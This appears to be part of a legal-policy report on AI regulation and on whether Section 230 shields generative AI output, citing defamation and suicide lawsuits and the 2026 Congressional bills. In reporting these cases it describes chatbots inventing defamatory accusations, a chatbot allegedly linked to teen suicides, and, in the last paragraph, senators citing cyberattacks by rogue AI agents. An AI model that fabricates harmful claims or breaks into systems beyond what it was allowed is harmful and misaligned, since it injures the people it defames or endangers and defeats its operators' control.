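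That last request is slightly in tension with the Center's brief in *Gonzalez* eleven months later, in which the Center warned that an exception for recommendations would undermine the whole law. The two positions can be reconciled, since Congress would list particular harms, while the *Gonzalez* plaintiffs wanted judges to create a general exception. Still, a platform cannot easily predict which recommended post will lead to a lawsuit over one of the listed harms.

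### Adding AI companies

By June 2023 Barrett was willing to consider a separate agency again. In *Safeguarding AI* (2023), Barrett and Justin Hendrix, who edits Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy, wrote that generative AI had prompted them to think "more broadly and ambitiously" about federal oversight. They praised a plan by Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution for one regulator covering social media, search, online marketplaces, app infrastructure and advertising technology. A single regulator could supervise companies like Google that work in several of these businesses. They would add providers of general-purpose AI systems, and would accept either a new agency or a new branch of the FTC.

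The duties would have to change for AI companies. "Procedurally adequate" moderation is a test for services that host other people's posts, and it is hard to apply to a company whose own model writes the text. Disclosure requirements are easier to apply. Barrett and Hendrix want Congress to make AI companies reveal what is in their training data, how they filter out harmful material, how they restrain answers to dangerous prompts and their progress in understanding their own models. They also suggest that the regulator could have the authority over large language models that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had endorsed before the Senate. Altman had floated licensing highly capable models.

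They were skeptical of this endorsement because OpenAI and its competitors planned to keep releasing products whether or not regulation came. They also accused Meta of publicly asking for regulation for years while its lobbyists quietly opposed specific proposals. Barrett had been more trusting in 2020, when he took up Facebook's prevalence idea.

### What independence now means

All these plans relied to some degree on a regulator that could resist the White House. Barrett had also dismissed Trump's 2020 executive order partly on the grounds that the FCC and FTC were independent. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

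In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held on June 29 that this protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them, and that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises that power. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that courts had at first applied broadly to protect members of other boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court left open whether the ruling applies to the Federal Reserve. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that the decision would upset the structure of bodies such as the FCC, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

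A Digital Regulatory Agency that enforced duties against companies would almost certainly fall under the same rule. Congress could still require Senate confirmation, but a president could fire the members from the other party and leave their seats empty. Brill worried that the agency would be caught between the two parties, but control by one party is now the likelier danger.

Barrett and Warnke had anticipated part of this. They asked whether anyone would want an FTC chairman "harassing Facebook, YouTube, or Twitter" for a president with a grudge. They answered that a vengeful president could also misuse the tax authorities or the military, so the possibility of abuse could not settle the matter. That argument still holds after *Slaughter* because it never depended on the commissioners' independence, but the risk it accepts is now larger. Their ban on content decisions therefore matters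 more. Courts could enforce it against a commission under the president's control, although it would not stop that commission from investigating only the platforms he dislikes.

### The 2026 bills

Members of Congress who want a regulator for advanced AI have mostly stopped asking for an independent one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes as far as licensing, requiring approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but it has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, which is some progress given the partisan hostility Barrett and Hendrix expected in 2023.

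Trahan also wrote the 2022 House bill from which Barrett and Warnke took the name of their digital bureau. That bill would have put the bureau in the FTC. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier version of her AI bill, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the regulator's head without Senate confirmation. Barrett wanted several leaders from both parties, each confirmed by the Senate. After *Slaughter*, a president could fire either kind of regulator, but confirmation hearings and colleagues from the other party would still make it harder to act unnoticed.

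The FRONTIER Act's reach is also narrower. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Barrett and Hendrix set no such minimum for the general-purpose AI providers they wanted to cover. Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than any of them with a bill that would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligent systems, as Maura Barrett (2026) reported for Scripps News in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

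## Whether the shield covers what generative AI produces

Barrett does not seem to have said publicly whether Section 230 covers what generative AI produces. His statements about AI companies' responsibilities are more general, and most date from June 2023, when he and Justin Hendrix published *Safeguarding AI*.

Barrett and Hendrix wrote there that lawmakers should not give generative AI the deference that social media companies had "enjoyed for so long." They were complaining that social media companies had escaped sustained federal regulation of any kind, which is a broader complaint than one about the liability shield. The report never names Section 230 and mentions the shield only once, when it says that Meta's lobbyists had worked to keep that protection for social media platforms.

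Their first recommendation to government is that federal and state agencies enforce existing criminal, consumer protection, privacy and antitrust law against AI companies. They cite an FTC warning that its ban on unfair or deceptive conduct applies to designers who release potentially harmful technology without taking reasonable measures to prevent injury. This standard is close to Citron's reasonable-steps test, except that an agency would enforce it.

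Barrett and Hendrix did not recommend that Congress change Section 230. Their recommendations also leave out private lawsuits, so the report does not help someone who wants to know whether they can sue over a chatbot's false statements. They did advise enforcing existing law, but companies have used Section 230 as a defense against the FTC. In 2022, Barrett and Warnke asked Congress to rule out that defense for platforms. Barrett and Hendrix did not ask for the same change for AI companies. If courts decided that Section 230 covers AI output, some of the enforcement they wanted would be harder.

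They were stricter with the companies. They pointed out that drug makers run years of trials before selling anything and that nobody tests a new airplane design with passengers on board. They argued that AI companies should likewise keep a "deeply imperfect" system in the lab. Applied literally, that would have kept every major chatbot of 2023 off the market, since all of them made up facts. In an interview that month, reported in VOA's *Generative AI Might Make It Easier to Target Journalists, Researchers Say*, Barrett warned that the technology would make it easier to harass reporters and produce disinformation. He said Congress would need to find a way to force the industry to pay attention if it moved too slowly, but he did not discuss who should pay for the harm.

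Barrett also wrote in his 2020 report that a company can be held responsible for content it creates itself. Applied to AI, this suggests that a company should answer for what its chatbot writes, but that is an inference. Barrett was describing the law on websites two years before ChatGPT existed, and he may not think that a model "creates" text in the same sense.

Hendrix, at least, knew about the debate. In March 2023 he interviewed several people about it, including the lawyer Jess Miers, for Tech Policy Press' *Generative AI, Section 230 and Liability*. Their opinions are not evidence of what Barrett thinks.

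### Applying the statute to a chatbot

The shield covers other people's expression but not a company's own, as the Third Circuit stressed in the TikTok case. A chatbot's answer usually draws on the work of the people who wrote its training data, the user who wrote the prompt and the company that built the model. Courts applying the material contribution test from *Force* therefore have to decide who is responsible for the part that breaks the law.

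Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a local roofer, and the answer quotes and links to a customer's false review: "He took my deposit and never came back." The chatbot's company has a good claim to the shield here, because the customer wrote the accusation and the chatbot only found and repeated it. JD Supra's *Defamatory Bots and Section 230* notes that AI products can relay information from other people in this way.

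An AI company might keep the shield even if the quotation were misleading. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man complained that Google's search results had run together fragments of two court cases, so that his name appeared right after the words "indecency with a child." The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google because it had only made automated edits to someone else's text. This may be the most helpful precedent for an AI company, although every word in that search result came from the page it linked to.

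A chatbot might also summarize several accurate articles and add an accusation that none of them makes. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says something like this happened to it. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, customers canceled contracts in late 2024 after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, when in fact no government had ever sued it.

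In a case like this, the accusation makes the text unlawful, and no outside author supplied it. An AI company could reply that its model only recombines what other people have written. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* answers with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has come across before. The article's author works for a firm that is suing Google over its chatbot, but the answer is a good one. If recombining old words made a text somebody else's, the shield would also cover newspapers' own articles.

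The company could also argue that its model is neutral, since nobody at Google decided to accuse Wolf River, just as nobody at Facebook decided to promote Hamas. That argument worked for Facebook because Hamas had written the posts. Section 230 leaves the injured person to sue the author, but when a model invents an accusation, there is no author to sue other than the company.

A German court has reached a similar conclusion under its own law. Techdirt's *Liability stories* describes a 2026 injunction in which the Regional Court of Munich found that the AI summaries above Google's search results are Google's own content. The summaries had tied two publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies, and the linked sources did not support the connection. The ruling has no authority in the United States, where the statute is different, but the judges faced nearly the same factual question.

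In a third case, a user types the false claim that a neighbor stole from the church fund and asks the chatbot to turn it into a convincing Facebook post. The company would probably keep the shield, because the defamatory accusation came from the user. If the model added that the neighbor took $40,000 and had done it before, the company would have trouble defending those details. It would also have trouble if the user had only asked for something damaging about the neighbor and the model had come up with the accusation.

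When the user publishes the post, Facebook has its ordinary protection, because the user and the chatbot are both sources outside Facebook. The chatbot's developer is in a different position, so a company that both runs the chatbot and hosts the post could be shielded for hosting it but not for generating it.

### The argument over coverage

Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, argued in early 2023 that Section 230 would not protect ChatGPT, because a model that writes text is at least a co-creator of it. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the statute, agree. Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* quotes Cox as saying that when ChatGPT creates content that somebody later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense."

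Cox's reasoning is a little too simple. He said a provider must not have contributed to the creation or development of the content at all, whereas courts ask whether it contributed to the illegality. In the case of the dictated post, the company would lose the shield under Cox's test but probably keep it under the courts' test. Judges also have no duty to follow what a law's authors say about it 27 years later.

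People often cite Justice Neil Gorsuch on the same side. During the argument in *Gonzalez* in February 2023, he said that AI generates poetry and polemics, which would be "content that goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and so would not be protected. But he then asked the lawyer to assume this was right and moved on to recommendations. The remark shows how one justice was inclined to think, and the Court did not decide the point.

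Gorsuch was borrowing from the statute, which covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content." Those words help the other side a little, since a summary is a kind of digest, but they establish only that a chatbot company can be the sort of business the law protects. The company would still have to show that the information came from someone else.

Miers makes the fullest case for coverage in *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (Techdirt, 2023). She argues that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it, and that it predicts text from material other people wrote, much as a search engine does when it completes a query. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also favors coverage. Miers's argument is persuasive for the dictated post and reasonable for the quoted review, but weak for Wolf River's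 complaint, because a customer who searches for a solar company is not asking for a false report of a lawsuit.

Some opponents of coverage support Section 230 in other contexts. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told the Supreme Court in *Gonzalez* that the law shields recommendations. But its *Sorry Sydney* argues that generative AI is not shielded and should not be, because the public would bear the harm from a barely tested technology while the companies kept the profits. This resembles Barrett's complaint about a hidden subsidy, although he has not applied it to AI.

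Perault himself warned that without the shield, AI companies would face a "compliance minefield," according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. So far, the largest developers have kept releasing models even though most experts doubted that they had any protection. Small companies are a harder case, because a start-up that builds a product on another company's model could be sued over an answer it did not write and could not have predicted. *Generative AI Meets Section 230* (Cistulli, 2026) examines what reform would mean for start-ups that use generative AI.

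Peter Henderson and colleagues take a middle position in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024). They consider how defamation law, criminal law and wrongful death claims would apply to the kinds of harmful output that testers provoke from models. They conclude that AI should not have blanket immunity, but that how Section 230 applies depends on how the particular system works. The three cases above support this conclusion, since the same chatbot could produce all three answers.

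Their approach shares a drawback with Citron's original test. A judge who needs evidence about technical details can seldom dismiss a case early. Henderson and colleagues also warn courts to consider which designs their rulings encourage. A company that wanted to keep the shield might build a system that mostly quotes its sources. That would reduce invented accusations, but the system would also reproduce other people's lies more accurately.

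### What has happened in court

AI companies have rarely relied on Section 230. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (April 2026) found that many of the first lawsuits over conversational AI rest on theories that do not depend on the statute.

*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first such defamation case to reach a judgment. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint, and it replied that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI won in May 2025 without relying on Section 230, and the judge did not rule on it. She found that the journalist had not believed the answer, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no loss.

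Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. Wolf River has an advantage over Walters because it says that customers believed the false claim and took their business elsewhere. There is no known ruling on Section 230 in the case, and it is unclear whether Google has raised it.

A newer case against Google has advanced further in court. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's Bard chatbot called him a child rapist and offered arguments for executing him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let his suit proceed on July 24, 2026. She called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided this stage on ordinary defamation precedents. Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately biased the model against him. He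 says he learned this from the chatbot, a questionable source given that his suit is about its fabrications. Adams would not dismiss that theory before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

The other main group of cases concerns suicide and violence. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* began with the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. He had formed an attachment to a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character, and shot himself in February 2024 after telling it that he was coming home, according to The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025). His mother sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot. Character Technologies moved to dismiss on First Amendment grounds and did not invoke Section 230. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including product liability claims over the app's design. She was not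 prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

That July, the same judge refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT influenced their son's suicide. They sued on August 26, 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025). OpenAI listed Section 230 among the defenses in its answer that November. Defendants routinely list every defense they might want later, so this does not show that OpenAI expects to win on it. No court is known to have ruled on that defense in the case. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* describes seven more suits filed against OpenAI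 in November.

The companies' reluctance may be tactical. The First Amendment defense is strongest if a chatbot's output is the company's own expression, while Section 230 helps only if the output is someone else's. A company may plead both, but each argument makes the other a little less convincing. Pleading both is riskiest in the Third Circuit, where the judges in *Anderson* used a platform's First Amendment rights as a reason to deny it Section 230 protection.

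### How a company can win without the shield

Losing the shield does not make a company liable. As Public Knowledge said after the *Gonzalez* ruling, plaintiffs "still have to state a plausible legal claim." In a defamation case, they have to show that someone else received a false statement and could reasonably take it as fact. They also have to prove fault, which for a private person usually means negligence. A public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

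That is hard to show when a machine wrote the sentence and no employee had read it, but it becomes easier once the victim has complained. Under *Zeran*, a platform keeps its shield even when it knows a post is defamatory, but if an AI company has no shield, an unanswered complaint could be the best evidence against it. The Munich publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter before going to court.

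Families who sue over a death face the same problems of duty and causation that Herrick would have faced against Grindr, because someone else committed the final act. OpenAI is making this kind of argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in October 2026, a woman whose husband died in the attack told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

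The First Amendment applies to civil lawsuits over speech as well as to legislation. The Supreme Court established in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that a court exercises government power when it awards damages for speech, as Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* explains. Henderson, Volokh and the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argue that the Constitution protects AI output largely for the sake of the people who use it. Henderson expects this protection to constrain many lawsuits, according to Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful*.

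These defenses take longer to end a lawsuit than Section 230 is supposed to. Walters sued in June 2023, and OpenAI needed almost two years to win. A small developer might not be able to afford a case that long.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal tried to settle the question in June 2023 with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The bill would have removed the shield against civil claims and criminal charges over conduct involving the use or provision of generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting, according to Fortune (2025).

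The word "use" made the bill broader than its title suggests. A forum that offered members an AI tool for editing their posts might have lost its protection for those posts, even if the tool had changed only punctuation. Reason's *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish* (2023) opposed the bill on the more basic ground that AI needs the same protection the early internet had. A narrower bill could deny protection only for unlawful material that the model itself added. Courts may well reach that result under the existing wording.

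The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have removed a defense without giving anyone a new right to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue the developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Plaintiffs would no longer have to argue over whether a chatbot is a product, an issue that took up much of the *Garcia* case, but they would still have to prove that a defect caused the harm.

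Lawmakers are also considering harms other than chatbot speech. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026 a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, citing cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Section 230 would matter much less in such cases. An agent that breaks into a computer has not published anything, so its developer could hardly claim to be hosting somebody else's information.
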